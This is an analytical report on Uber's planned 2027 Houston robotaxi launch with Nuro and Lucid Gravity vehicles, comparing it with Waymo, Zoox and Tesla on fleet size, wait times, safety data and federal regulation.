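Parking is therefore the tighter limit if the 50,000 square feet is all the space Uber has, but that figure may cover only the building and not a parking lot outside. Uber's choice of 40 chargers suggests that it either has more land or expects many of the cars to be on the road at any time. But it still needs somewhere to put the whole fleet when a hurricane approaches.

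A first fleet of 50 to 100 cars would fit comfortably in the depot. If each car made 25 trips a day, 100 cars would provide 2,500 daily rides in a city of about 2.3 million people. That is enough for residents to notice the service, but too few to change how most of them travel.

If Uber put more cars in one depot, distance would become a problem. A car working 15 miles away drives 30 empty miles per round trip. At an average of 25 miles an hour on surface streets, one round trip a day takes 72 minutes, in which the car could have carried one or two more passengers. Philip Henry de Frahan, Uber's head of infrastructure for autonomous vehicles, told Axios that a badly placed depot is a mistake a company will "eat for the next 10 to 20 years". He said Uber chooses sites using anonymized data on where riders start and end their trips.

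Ming Maa, chief executive of Moove AV, which manages Waymo's robotaxis in Phoenix, says a mid-sized market needs four to six facilities. Moove makes money from this kind of work, so Maa has a reason to favor more sites, but the driving times support his estimate. Houston is larger than that, and Uber has announced only two sites there, so a third lease would be better evidence of a citywide service than a promise to expand.

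### What riders would notice first

Long waits would probably be the first sign that Uber had too few cars or had spread them too thinly. If free cars are scattered at random, the average straight-line distance to the nearest one is half the square root of the area per free car. The figures below assume that the road distance is 1.3 times as long and the car averages 20 miles an hour.

| Service area | Free cars | Average distance by road | Average wait |
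|---|---|---|---|
| 100 square miles | 40 | 1.0 mile | 3 minutes |
| 640 square miles, about the size of the city | 40 | 2.6 miles | 8 minutes |
| 640 square miles | 10 | 5.2 miles | 16 minutes |

These waits are a good reason for Uber to begin with a small service area. Riders may not notice the shortage of robotaxis directly, because Uber can send a human driver when no robotaxi is near, but it could be why someone who repeatedly requests a robotaxi keeps getting an ordinary car.

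Cars blocking streets would annoy many people besides their riders. Khosrowshahi acknowledged on the August call that self-driving cars had struggled around school buses and emergency vehicles, and when power failures knocked out traffic lights. A worker from a depot 15 miles away could take more than half an hour to reach a stuck car, so Uber's partner will need crews waiting around the service area. Repeated reports of Gravitys blocking the same intersections would suggest that remote staff could not free them and that crews were too far away.

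Storms are harder to handle because Nuro's cars stop in heavy rain, so the whole fleet could need help at once. If 60 cars stopped together and five operators spent three minutes on each, it would take 36 minutes to help them all. Uber can reduce the number of stopped cars by refusing new bookings before the rain arrives, but its robotaxis would then be unavailable just when more people want a ride.

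Waymo issued a recall in May 2026 over cars that entered flooded roads in San Antonio, AV Fleet Tech reports, so Uber would be sensible to pause service briefly when Houston's streets flood. But frequent pauses in ordinary summer rain would be a commercial problem, because rent, staff and cars cost nearly as much on a day with no trips as on a normal day.

A long power cut would be worse. Hurricane Beryl knocked out electricity to more than two million homes and businesses in the Houston area in July 2024, and some waited over a week to get it back. On the assumptions above, a robotaxi can run for about a day and a half on a full battery. Without backup power at the depot or a charging site that still had electricity, Uber would have to rely on its human drivers until power returned.

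## Competing with Waymo and Zoox in Houston

By the time Uber launches its robotaxis in Houston, Waymo will have carried the public there for more than a year. Anyone in the city can already book a Waymo, while Zoox has only started testing. Uber's best advantage is probably that its app can also send a human driver to the many places robotaxis don't go. This is a good reason for people to keep the app, though it gives them little reason to choose a Lucid Gravity over a Waymo.

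### Waymo's Houston service so far

Waymo was the second company to offer driverless rides in Houston. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, briefly ran a service there before GM shut it down, according to Axios' *Waymo introduces autonomous rides in Houston* (2026). KPRC (2026) reported that Waymo tested in the city for more than six months before opening to the public on February 24, 2026. It started with a couple of dozen Jaguar I-PACE electric SUVs and invited people from a waiting list in batches.

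Waymo's first Houston service area covered about 25 square miles of the area inside I-610, the freeway that circles the inner city, including downtown, Midtown, Montrose and the Heights (map in KERA News, 2026). At the time, Waymo served 140 square miles in Austin and 60 in San Antonio. In May it announced plans to nearly double the Houston area before the World Cup by adding East Downtown, the Texas Medical Center, NRG Stadium and parts of northeast Houston (Axios, *Waymo nearly doubles Houston service area before World Cup*, 2026). KPRC's *Waymo expands Houston robotaxi service area ahead of FIFA World Cup events* (2026) puts the new total at nearly 50 square miles.

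Waymo's Houston service area does not seem to have grown much since. Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week in October, all of it in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It therefore covers about 8% of Houston's land, but a much larger share of the city's offices, hospitals and bars.

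Waymo dropped its Houston waiting list on August 20. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports more than 100,000 Houston riders since February, about one for every 23 residents, though some were World Cup visitors. Waymo opened in Dallas on the same February day as in Houston and had nearly 150,000 riders there by August 4. Houston may have had fewer cars, so its lower count doesn't show that its residents are less interested.

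*Waymo launches driverless rides for teens in Houston* (Barbee, 2026) reports that teenagers as young as 13 have been able to book a Waymo in Houston and ride without an adult since December 2. A teenager's account must be linked to a parent's or guardian's, and the teenager can bring up to three friends, according to the Chinese financial news report *Waymo开放青少年Robotaxi服务 家庭用户成增长关键* (CFi.CN, 2026). When Waymo first offered these accounts in Phoenix in 2025, the minimum age was 14. Parents there could follow a trip if the teenager shared it, and specially trained support staff could involve parents if something went wrong (Claims Journal, 2025). Waymo is catching up with Uber, which already had teen accounts, but some parents will prefer a car without a stranger in the front seat, and their children may keep using Waymo's app as adults.

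Waymo does not appear to have published its current fleet size, typical fares or waiting times for Houston. Nationally, it had more than 4,000 cars in early September, according to MATR's *Waymo and Zoox Expand Robotaxi Services Across U.S. Cities* (2026). An even split among its 15 cities would give Houston about 270. The real number is probably lower, because Waymo started in Houston with few cars and has much larger services in California and Phoenix.

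Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Collins, 2026) attributes these targets to people familiar with the plans who spoke to the news site Semafor. The 2026 target looks ambitious because the fleet was still at about 4,000 on October 19, so Waymo would have had to add some 55 cars a day to double it by New Year. But even if Waymo reached only 10,000 cars by the end of 2027, it would average more than 600 in each of its present cities, while Uber's first Houston fleet may be no more than 100.

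### Why Waymo stopped using freeways

Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets on November 11, 2026, after two incidents in California. On November 5, three of its driverless cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers slow all the lanes behind them. Video of that attempt spread widely, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

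California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded by banning Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo's history probably mattered as much as the two incidents, because its cars had also entered construction zones in May and the department had restricted them then. Sataua (2026) writes in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo made corrections, but its cars kept driving into active work zones.

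The ban applies only in California. Waymo chose to stop freeway rides elsewhere, and it continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Both the ban and the wider suspension were in force on November 18, and Waymo had not given a date for resuming. California will lift its restrictions when Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. After the May incidents, Waymo took about two months to resume freeway rides, starting in Phoenix, as Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reported in July. A second round of fixes will probably face closer scrutiny, so the suspension is most likely still in place in early December.

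Waymo's suspension of US freeway trips did not take away any service Houston riders had. Waymo had offered freeway trips in only five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The suspension probably makes Houston wait longer for freeway trips. In August, Waymo was about to start driverless freeway tests in Dallas, which it called "the final step before offering these routes to public riders" in *From the road* (Waymo, 2026). It does not appear to have announced that step for Houston.

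The lack of freeway driving is only a nuisance within the current service area, which at 50 square miles is equivalent to a square about seven miles on a side. A five-mile trip at 25 miles an hour takes 12 minutes. On longer trips it is a serious handicap. Twenty miles, a little less than the drive from downtown to Bush Intercontinental, takes 48 minutes at that speed but 22 minutes on a freeway at 55. Few people would choose the slower ride to catch a plane, and the car could have used the extra time to serve another passenger. When Waymo began freeway rides in November 2025, Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) described them as helping the company compete with taxis and ride-hailing.

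Waymo's suspension of freeway rides helps Uber a little, since Nuro also keeps its driverless cars off freeways for now. If Waymo is still off the freeways next summer, the two services will have the same weakness. But the suspension should also lower expectations of Nuro. Waymo drove autonomously on freeways for years before it carried the public there, and its cars still had trouble with cones and closed lanes, which are common on Houston's freeways. Nuro is unlikely to solve these problems in the few months before a mid-2027 launch.

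### Waymo's mistakes in Texas

Waymo's best-documented error in Houston is a car's attempt in March to enter a carpool lane the wrong way. When Waymo confirmed its Houston expansion in May, it answered questions about its recall over flooded roads in San Antonio by saying that its data show it makes roads safer, according to ABC13's *Waymo announces expansion of service in Houston ahead of FIFA World Cup* (2026). That may well be true on average, but it doesn't explain why a car drove into deep water or how the cars will handle Houston's next storm.

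There seem to be no known cases of a Waymo in Houston passing a stopped school bus or driving into a flooded street. This is only mildly reassuring because Houston, unlike Austin, has no public dashboard of incidents involving self-driving cars, according to Axios. The Texas Department of Transportation's crash database includes crashes involving these cars, but it would not normally include a car that turns the wrong way without hitting anything.

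These mistakes could hurt Uber too. Many Houston residents already doubt that self-driving cars are safe, and someone who sees a video of a stranded Waymo may not distinguish between its software and Nuro's.

### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo's latest safety comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The rates below are crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

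| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with NHTSA. Its researchers estimate the human crash rate from police crash records and traffic volumes in the same cities, excluding freeways. They adjust that rate to reflect where Waymo's cars drive most, because a mile downtown is riskier than a mile in a quiet suburb. They also raise the human injury crash rate to account for the 32% of such crashes they assume are never reported to police.

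The last adjustment favors Waymo, but without it, the human injury rate would fall to about 2.56 crashes per million miles and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower. Waymo did the analysis itself, which is a reason for caution, but it used public crash reports and lists which ones it counted, so other researchers can repeat the work. According to Quartz (2026), the research has also been peer reviewed, and part of it was done with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

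Quartz also reports analysts' objections that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped, and that the worst crashes are too rare to support firm conclusions. The second objection is now weaker, because Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance, a gap that chance is very unlikely to explain. But these figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they do not establish how much Waymo reduces deaths alone.

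Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of its miles were driven by a system that is no longer on the road. That is a good reason to give recent miles more weight. Reimer also thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people if they are to expand. This is a judgment about what the public will accept, and Waymo's current figures show less than a tenfold reduction in injuries compared with human drivers.

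A more important limitation for Houston is that the comparison counts only collisions. The three cars in the construction closure hit nobody, so they would not raise the injury rate, even though the workers there were at risk. A ban from freeways could therefore be justified even if Waymo is much safer than human drivers on city streets.

Houston is not among the five cities. Austin is probably the best guide, since it has the same state laws and some of the same weather. Waymo had 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had. It had no crashes with serious injuries over 21 million miles, but human drivers would have had only three or four, so this result is encouraging but only weak evidence.

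Nuro's fleet is too small to produce comparable evidence by mid-2027. A cautious customer comparing the two services next summer would have good statistical evidence for Waymo but would mostly have to rely on Nuro's own claims.

### Partners in Austin, rivals in Houston

Waymo is also one of Uber's suppliers. Insurance Journal reported that, as of June 2026, the two companies worked together in Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix, while Waymo operated independently in Houston, Dallas, San Francisco and Los Angeles. In Austin and Atlanta, people can book a Waymo only through Uber, according to InnovationMap Houston's *Waymo has arrived*.

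| Market | Where riders book a Waymo | Uber's own robotaxi plans |
|---|---|---|
| Austin and Atlanta | Uber's app only | Offers Waymo's cars |
| Phoenix | Waymo's app or Uber's | Offers Waymo's cars |
| Dallas | Waymo's app | Offers Avride's cars |
| San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo's app | Lucid and Nuro, early 2027 |
| Houston | Waymo's app | Lucid and Nuro, mid-2027 |

Where Uber and Waymo are partners, Waymo reaches Uber's customers without persuading them to install another app, and Uber gets a mature robotaxi without paying to develop it. In return, Waymo has to let Uber control the relationship with the rider, and Uber comes to depend on a supplier that could leave. Waymo's decision to open Houston, Dallas, San Antonio and Orlando on its own app suggests the company no longer thinks it needs Uber to find riders.

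If the Gravity works in Houston, Uber will earn fares and also have an alternative to Waymo, which will strengthen its position when the two negotiate over Austin or Atlanta. If it fails, Waymo will know that Uber has one fewer option. Waymo might also respond to the competition by withdrawing from the partnership when its contracts allow. But Uber began offering a rival robotaxi in Dallas in December 2025, CBS News reported, and Uber and Waymo were still working together six months later.

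### What Zoox plans to do

Zoox named Houston and San Diego as its newest markets in early September 2026, bringing its total to 12 US locations, according to WOAI's *Zoox Autonomous Vehicles are Headed to the Space City* (2026). Zoox was beginning supervised tests, according to MATR. It does not appear to have carried members of the public in Houston yet. Some coverage made the tests sound like the start of a taxi service, such as CultureMap Houston's *Amazon's Zoox robotaxi service gears up to hit Houston roads* (2026), which described Zoox as the latest operator competing for local riders.

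Zoox's own car has no steering wheel or pedals, so Zoox has to run supervised tests in an ordinary car fitted with its sensors and then switch to its own. Nuro avoids this extra step by keeping the Gravity's controls.

The missing controls also mean that the car needs exemptions from federal safety standards. In August 2025, NHTSA granted Zoox one for demonstrations, which allowed it to give free rides. To charge fares, Zoox needs a separate commercial exemption. A manufacturer can apply by arguing that its vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards, and NHTSA asks for public comments before it decides. Such exemptions have normally lasted at most two years, with a usual cap of 2,500 vehicles a year, or about 210 for each of Zoox's 12 locations if spread evenly.

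Zoox would need federal permission even with a Texas authorization. Without the commercial exemption, it could still offer free rides in Houston, which would undercut rivals that charge. If Zoox moved from first tests to first riders as quickly as Waymo did, it could open in spring 2027, before Uber, but that is probably too optimistic given the change of vehicle. Waymo is a much larger threat to Uber's launch, and Tesla is another rival.

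### What Uber can offer as a late entrant

Uber starts with many customers who regularly use its app and have a payment card saved in it. It can send a Lucid Gravity when one of them requests a ride. Waymo had to build its customer base in Houston from nothing.

The evidence that this matters is mixed. Waymo provides more than 500,000 rides a week with about 4,000 cars, or roughly 18 a day per car. Uber's chief executive has put the daily figure for robotaxis on Uber's network between the mid-20s and low 30s, which suggests that Uber keeps cars busier. But the comparison is loose, because Waymo's average includes cars being repaired or tested, and some of its 4,000 cars run through Uber. Waymo has also grown from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to ten times that, mostly through its own app, so having to install another app clearly doesn't deter everyone.

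Uber's human drivers are a firmer advantage. Waymo can't currently take someone from the Heights to Bush Intercontinental or to a suburb 25 miles away. Uber can send a driver for those trips, and for trips in heavy rain, when Nuro's cars stop. People who use both services will therefore keep Uber's app even if they prefer Waymo's cars.

However, Uber already has this advantage without any robotaxis in Houston, so it protects Uber's existing business more than it helps the new one. Mixing robotaxis with human drivers could even put off people who specifically want a driverless car. Raul Gallegos, an officer of the National Federation of the Blind of Texas, welcomed Waymo's opening because blind riders could expect the same reliable service each time for themselves and their guide dogs. Uber could win over such riders by letting them insist on a robotaxi, but some would then have to wait longer.

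The Gravity should be more comfortable than Waymo's Jaguar, and it has a third row. The Jaguar seats only four passengers because nobody may sit in the driver's seat, so a family of five needs two cars. The Gravity's extra seats would help groups, but most ride-hailing trips carry only one or two people. Waymo also opened a roomier vehicle, the Ojai van, to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). It could bring the van to Houston before or soon after Uber's launch.

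The Gravity's price is less of a handicap if the cars stay busy. A robotaxi that cost $25,000 less would save about $14 a day over five years, or 55 cents a trip at 25 trips a day and $1.37 a trip at ten. The difference would matter most in Uber's first months, before it had many regular riders.

There seems to be no public evidence that Houstonians would pay more for a larger robotaxi, or that Uber plans to charge them more. Uber could easily afford to charge less. A $5 discount on each of the 2,500 daily rides that a fleet of 100 might provide would cost about $4.6 million a year, which is tiny compared with the $10 billion it has committed to autonomous vehicles. But Waymo could match the discount, since it borrowed $5 billion in October on top of raising $16 billion in equity. Once both services are open, anyone with the two apps can compare prices by requesting the same trip at the same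 time.

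## Competing with Tesla in Houston

Tesla has offered driverless rides in Houston since April 18, 2026, and its service area there is now about five times the size of Waymo's. But an independent count in late October found only 34 cars, and they would not pick up riders in some places on Tesla's map. Tesla is therefore a weaker rival than Waymo for now. It could become a strong one if it sends hundreds of Cybercabs, its cheap new two-seat robotaxis, to Houston around the time Uber launches.

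### From two cars to 34

Tesla started in Houston with Model Y SUVs and posted videos of them driving with nobody in the front seats. It did not disclose how many cars it had or what it would charge, according to Business Recorder's *Tesla expands robotaxi service to Dallas, Houston* (2026).

Tesla's first Houston service area covered about 25 square miles of suburbs, including Jersey Village and Willowbrook. It was nearly 14 miles northwest of downtown and had only two cars, according to Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch*, which took the car count from Robotaxi Tracker, an independent website. Tesla did not answer Axios' questions about the service.

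Tesla had so few cars that people could not rely on getting one. In May, a Reuters reporter got one ride on a weeknight, but the app canceled her second. She tried for another 30 minutes and then called an Uber, Moneywise reports.

Tesla expanded its Houston robotaxi service area to about 254 square miles on October 26. It now runs from the northwestern suburbs through downtown to Bellaire and has about 1.2 million residents, but leaves out both main airports, according to IT之家's *造型像火箭！特斯拉休斯顿Robotaxi服务范围扩至10倍，面积是Waymo的5倍* (2026). Lambert's *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (2026) reports that Robotaxi Tracker counted 34 driverless Model Ys in Houston that day.

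The table compares the two stages with a possible first fleet for Uber. As before, the wait times are based on the assumption that the cars are scattered at random and average 20 miles an hour.

| Service | Square miles | Cars | Square miles per car | Average wait if every car is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, April 2026 | 25 | 2 | 12.5 | 7 minutes |
| Tesla, late October 2026 | 254 | 34 | 7.5 | 5 minutes |
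| Uber, if it opens with 100 cars in 100 square miles | 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 2 minutes |

Tesla's coverage became denser because it added cars faster than territory. But real waits will be longer than these estimates, since some cars are always carrying passengers or charging. If only ten of the 34 cars were free, the average wait would be about 10 minutes. The free cars may also be far from riders, because the service area is long and narrow. A car waiting in the original suburban zone would need more than 40 minutes to reach a rider downtown at that speed.

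A company can quickly expand its service area without buying more cars, so the size of that area is poor evidence of how easily people can get a ride. This will also apply to Uber's first service area in Houston.

### Places on the map that Tesla would not serve

Two days after the expansion, Ethan McKanna, who created Robotaxi Tracker and worked at Tesla in the summer of 2026, reported that parts of downtown were off limits. When he placed a pickup pin well inside the published area, the app showed the location as unavailable. It also estimated about 40 minutes in the car for a two-block trip, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla’s rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly ‘fake’*.

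McKanna acknowledged that other companies' maps also include places their cars don't go, but he called Houston "by far the most egregious" case he had seen. This is one rider's account, and Tesla may have opened some of those places since. Tesla does not appear to have replied to him publicly.

In Dallas that spring, a Tesla robotaxi left another Reuters reporter a 15-minute walk from City Hall, although City Hall was on the company's map. A support agent told him the area was "restricted" and the service was still in beta, according to The Star's *Tesla’s robotaxi rollout features Texas-sized wait times* (2026).

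More complaints came from Texas in August, many of them from Tesla enthusiasts. One was about a 66-minute ride that covered 2.3 miles (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla 'Robotaxi' sold a 66-minute 2.3-mile ride*).

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, attributed the slow rollout in April to "convenience issues". He said the cars were so cautious that they sometimes got stuck, for instance at railroad crossings and broken traffic lights, or circled endlessly when construction blocked the road. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated vehicles, considers these likely signs that the technology is not ready, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026). Smith's reading seems fairer, because handling a broken traffic light is part of driving. Houston also has plenty of railroad crossings and construction.

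### How outsiders count the cars

Robotaxi Tracker combines rider reports with public data. It can miss a car nobody has reported, and it may keep counting one that Tesla has moved or retired. The Texas register relies on Tesla's own entries, which can include cars that don't yet carry passengers.

On November 29, the register listed 1,107 Cybercabs across Texas, but riders had logged only 518, according to *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026). Some of the gap exists because Tesla added 285 cars on November 26 alone, which left riders little time to spot them. Excluding those cars, the riders' count was 63% of the register's. The other unlogged cars could be in storage, in testing or unreported.

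The number of Cybercabs in service across Texas is therefore probably closer to 518 than to 1,107. The register has no figures by city, so it can't be used to check the count of 34 Model Ys in Houston. The true number could easily have been 40 or 50, but riders would probably have noticed if it had been several hundred.

### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

Tesla's cars drive using cameras, without the lidar and radar that Nuro adds. Their software therefore has to use the images to estimate how far away an object is, based on the object's size, its movement between frames and what the network has learned from other scenes. This usually works well, but it depends on the camera getting a usable picture.

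The main argument for cameras is that they cost little and let Tesla build robotaxis on the same lines as its ordinary cars, with no roof module to install and align. Tesla can also train the software on driving data from its customers' cars. Supporters add that people drive with their eyes, and that software using only one kind of sensor doesn't have to resolve conflicts between different kinds.

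Tesla builds the cars, writes the software and runs the app, so it keeps the whole fare. Uber will have to share its Houston fares with Nuro and probably a fleet partner. But Tesla also pays for every idle car itself, and when it runs short of cars, it has no human drivers to send. One reporter gave up on getting a Tesla and called an Uber instead.

The safety argument against relying on cameras is that one condition can blind all of them at once. Suppose a car is driving into a low sun at 45 miles an hour, and glare hides a stopped truck for two seconds. The car travels 132 feet in that time, about the distance it needs to brake firmly to a stop. Radar would still detect the truck, and lidar probably would too.

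NHTSA is investigating whether Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the driver-assistance system in Tesla's customer cars, detects when it can't see properly and warns the driver in time. By July 2026 the agency had moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) cites nine crashes in glare, fog, dust or similar conditions.

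In the same letter, NHTSA asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of a "vision-only" system. The title doesn't prove that Tesla's engineers wanted radar back. NHTSA also asked about a newer method of processing camera data that Tesla has described to investors, including how much it reduces glare.

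The investigation covers cars with a human at the wheel, and the robotaxis run a modified version of the software. But a robotaxi has no driver to warn, so if its cameras fail, it must detect the failure and stop safely by itself. The same weakness would therefore matter more in a robotaxi.

More sensors help a car detect an object but not necessarily understand it. Waymo's cars have both lidar and radar, yet they still drove into a closed construction zone. More sensors also don't keep a service running in a storm, and Nuro's cars stop in heavy rain. As of April, Tesla's service still shut down when it rained, according to Electrek's *Tesla launches ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston and Dallas with tiny geofences*. Houston has more than 100 rainy days a year, so if Tesla still does this, Uber could gain riders just by driving in light rain.

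### What Tesla's crash record shows

Tesla says its cars had driven nearly 226,000 miles in Houston without a driver by mid-October. That is far too few miles to establish whether they are safer than human drivers there.

Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in the cities Waymo used for its safety comparison, or 0.85 per 226,000 miles. A robotaxi fleet with the same injury crash rate would have a 43% chance (e^−0.85) of driving 226,000 miles without an injury crash, so even a perfect record over that distance would be very weak evidence of safety. Tesla would need about 800,000 miles in Houston without an injury crash for 95% confidence that its fleet was no worse than those drivers. If 34 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would reach that total in early April 2027.

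The national figures cover more miles but conflict with each other. Tesla published its first robotaxi safety report on October 22. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written summary, puts the distance at 4.99 million kilometers (3.1 million miles) across seven cities by October 18. Tesla claimed no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, and estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes. The summary's locations include California, where Tesla's cars have drivers, so some of those miles may not be driverless.

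The crash reports that Tesla must file with NHTSA list 24 driverless crashes in nearly 2 million miles through September, including one that put someone in the hospital, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla. That crash is hard to reconcile with Tesla's claim of no injuries. Tesla may have left out crashes that it blames on others, or those in which a remote operator was driving, but that would make its claim much less impressive.

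However, the federal reports don't justify the newsletter's title either. Twenty-four crashes in 2 million miles is about one every 83,000 miles, but the federal rules cover many minor collisions that human drivers would never report, including some that other people caused. Injury crashes are a better comparison. Human drivers would have had seven or eight over the same distance, so Tesla did considerably better if the hospital case was its only one.

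The driverless cars also seem to crash less often than Tesla's earlier robotaxis in Austin, nearly all of which had safety monitors on board. Fortune (2026) calculated that those crashed once every 57,000 miles. The driverless fleet's crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but the fleet was growing quickly. In July, Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. If that was the total to date, the fleet drove most of its 2 million miles in August and September, and its crash rate probably fell.

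Motorhead's more troubling finding is that a remote operator was steering and at fault in five of Tesla's robotaxi crashes, three of them since Tesla began removing the monitors in January. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. In at least four of the five Tesla crashes, the car had stopped or could not go on by itself. Remote driving is difficult because the operator sees the street through cameras and over a network that can lag. Nuro's staff may also move its cars remotely, so Uber should want to know how often and at what speed.

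Tesla has shared less about its crashes than its competitors have. As of April, it was marking its crash descriptions as confidential, while Waymo, Zoox and Nuro let NHTSA publish theirs, Electrek reported. That seems to have changed at least partly, because Motorhead drew on Tesla's descriptions in November. NHTSA had also opened an audit by October 2025, after finding numerous crashes that Tesla had reported several months or more late, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

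On December 2, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not say whether this included supervised driving. Until it does, nobody can use the number to calculate a driverless crash rate.

### The Cybercab and its federal review

The Cybercab has two seats and no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla put it into service in Austin on September 3 and in Dallas in November, and plans to start in Miami on December 10. IT之家 reported in October that people had photographed Cybercabs testing and waiting in Houston, but as of December 2 Tesla was still offering public rides there only in Model Ys. It does not appear to have said when Cybercabs will start carrying the public in Houston.

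NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's Cybercab on the day the car entered service. Tesla had certified that the Cybercab meets every federal safety standard that applies to it, and the agency wants to know how much that certification depends on Tesla's view that some standards don't apply, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

The clearest problem is that the Cybercab lacks the foot control that the brake standard requires. NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests to answer under oath, including some about mirrors and turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back. It also asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. If Tesla fitted and then removed them, it may have broken the rule against disabling required safety equipment. Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that Tesla replied by the extended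 deadline of October 30, but the only sentence in the public version declares the entire file confidential.

NHTSA is rewriting the brake rule. Its proposal would drop the requirement for hand or foot controls in cars that no human will ever drive, and it took comments until July 27, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The agency is working on eight such changes, which also cover wipers, lighting and mirrors, and hopes to finish them in the coming months. NHTSA says the existing standards remain in force until then.

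In 2022, Zoox made much the same argument as Tesla when it certified its own car, which has no manual controls. After a standoff of about two years with NHTSA, it agreed to seek an exemption. The agency granted one in the summer of 2026, which cleared the way for Zoox to charge passengers, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). Zoox therefore won't have to limit itself to free rides when it opens in Houston.

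An exemption would suit Tesla much less well, because the usual limit is 2,500 vehicles a year and Tesla already has more than 1,100 Cybercabs on the Texas list. NHTSA could also decide that the cars don't comply and press for a recall, which might take them off the road. But the agency clearly wants to allow cars without pedals, so it seems more likely to finish the new rules or negotiate than to ban the Cybercab. Tesla went from its second Cybercab city to its planned third in about three weeks, and could well reach Houston before Uber.

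This dispute does not affect the Gravity because it has ordinary controls. Even if NHTSA stopped the Cybercab, Tesla would still have its Model Ys, so Uber should not count on the regulator to remove a competitor.

### What the Cybercab would mean for Uber's fares

Tesla has begun to offer the Cybercab to selected private buyers for $29,990, according to a headline linked from Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. That is about $45,000 less than the Gravity, using the midpoint of the $70,000 to $80,000 range that Uber's chief executive has given. Spread over five years, the difference is about $25 a day, or 99 cents a trip at 25 trips a day and $2.47 at ten. The Cybercab's price may not reflect what it costs Tesla to build, so these figures are only a rough guide to the cost gap.

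A difference of a dollar a trip would not decide the competition by itself. Cleaning, charging and rescuing a Cybercab takes about as much work as doing the same for a Gravity, and by the earlier estimates, that labor costs more per day than either car. A stranded Cybercab may take more work to rescue, because a worker can't get in and drive it away.

Tesla could still set fares well below its costs. Its stock-market value was about $1.3 trillion in April, and much of that depends on investors' belief in robotaxis and self-driving software, so it has a strong reason to accept losses to gain market share. Tesla does not appear to have published its Houston fares, and there is no good evidence yet of how low it would set them.

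If Tesla cut its fares slightly, Uber could afford to match the cut on its robotaxis. The greater danger is to Uber's far larger business in Houston, rides with human drivers. If Tesla undercut those rides on short trips for one or two people, Uber would have to lower its fares too, and either earn less or pay its drivers less. If drivers left as a result, Uber's main advantage over both Tesla and Waymo would weaken.

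Uber would keep some customers whatever Tesla charged, because three friends going to dinner, or a couple with a child, would need two Cybercabs but could share one Gravity. However, Uber can't rely on groups to fill its cars.

The number of Cybercabs matters as much as their price. At 25 trips per car per day, Tesla's 34 Model Ys could provide 850 rides a day, too few to affect fares across the city. Five hundred Cybercabs could provide 12,500, five times as many as an initial Uber fleet of 100 could. Tesla added more than 250 to the Texas list in one day in November, so it could assemble a fleet of 500 in Houston within weeks if it had the depots and staff to run it.

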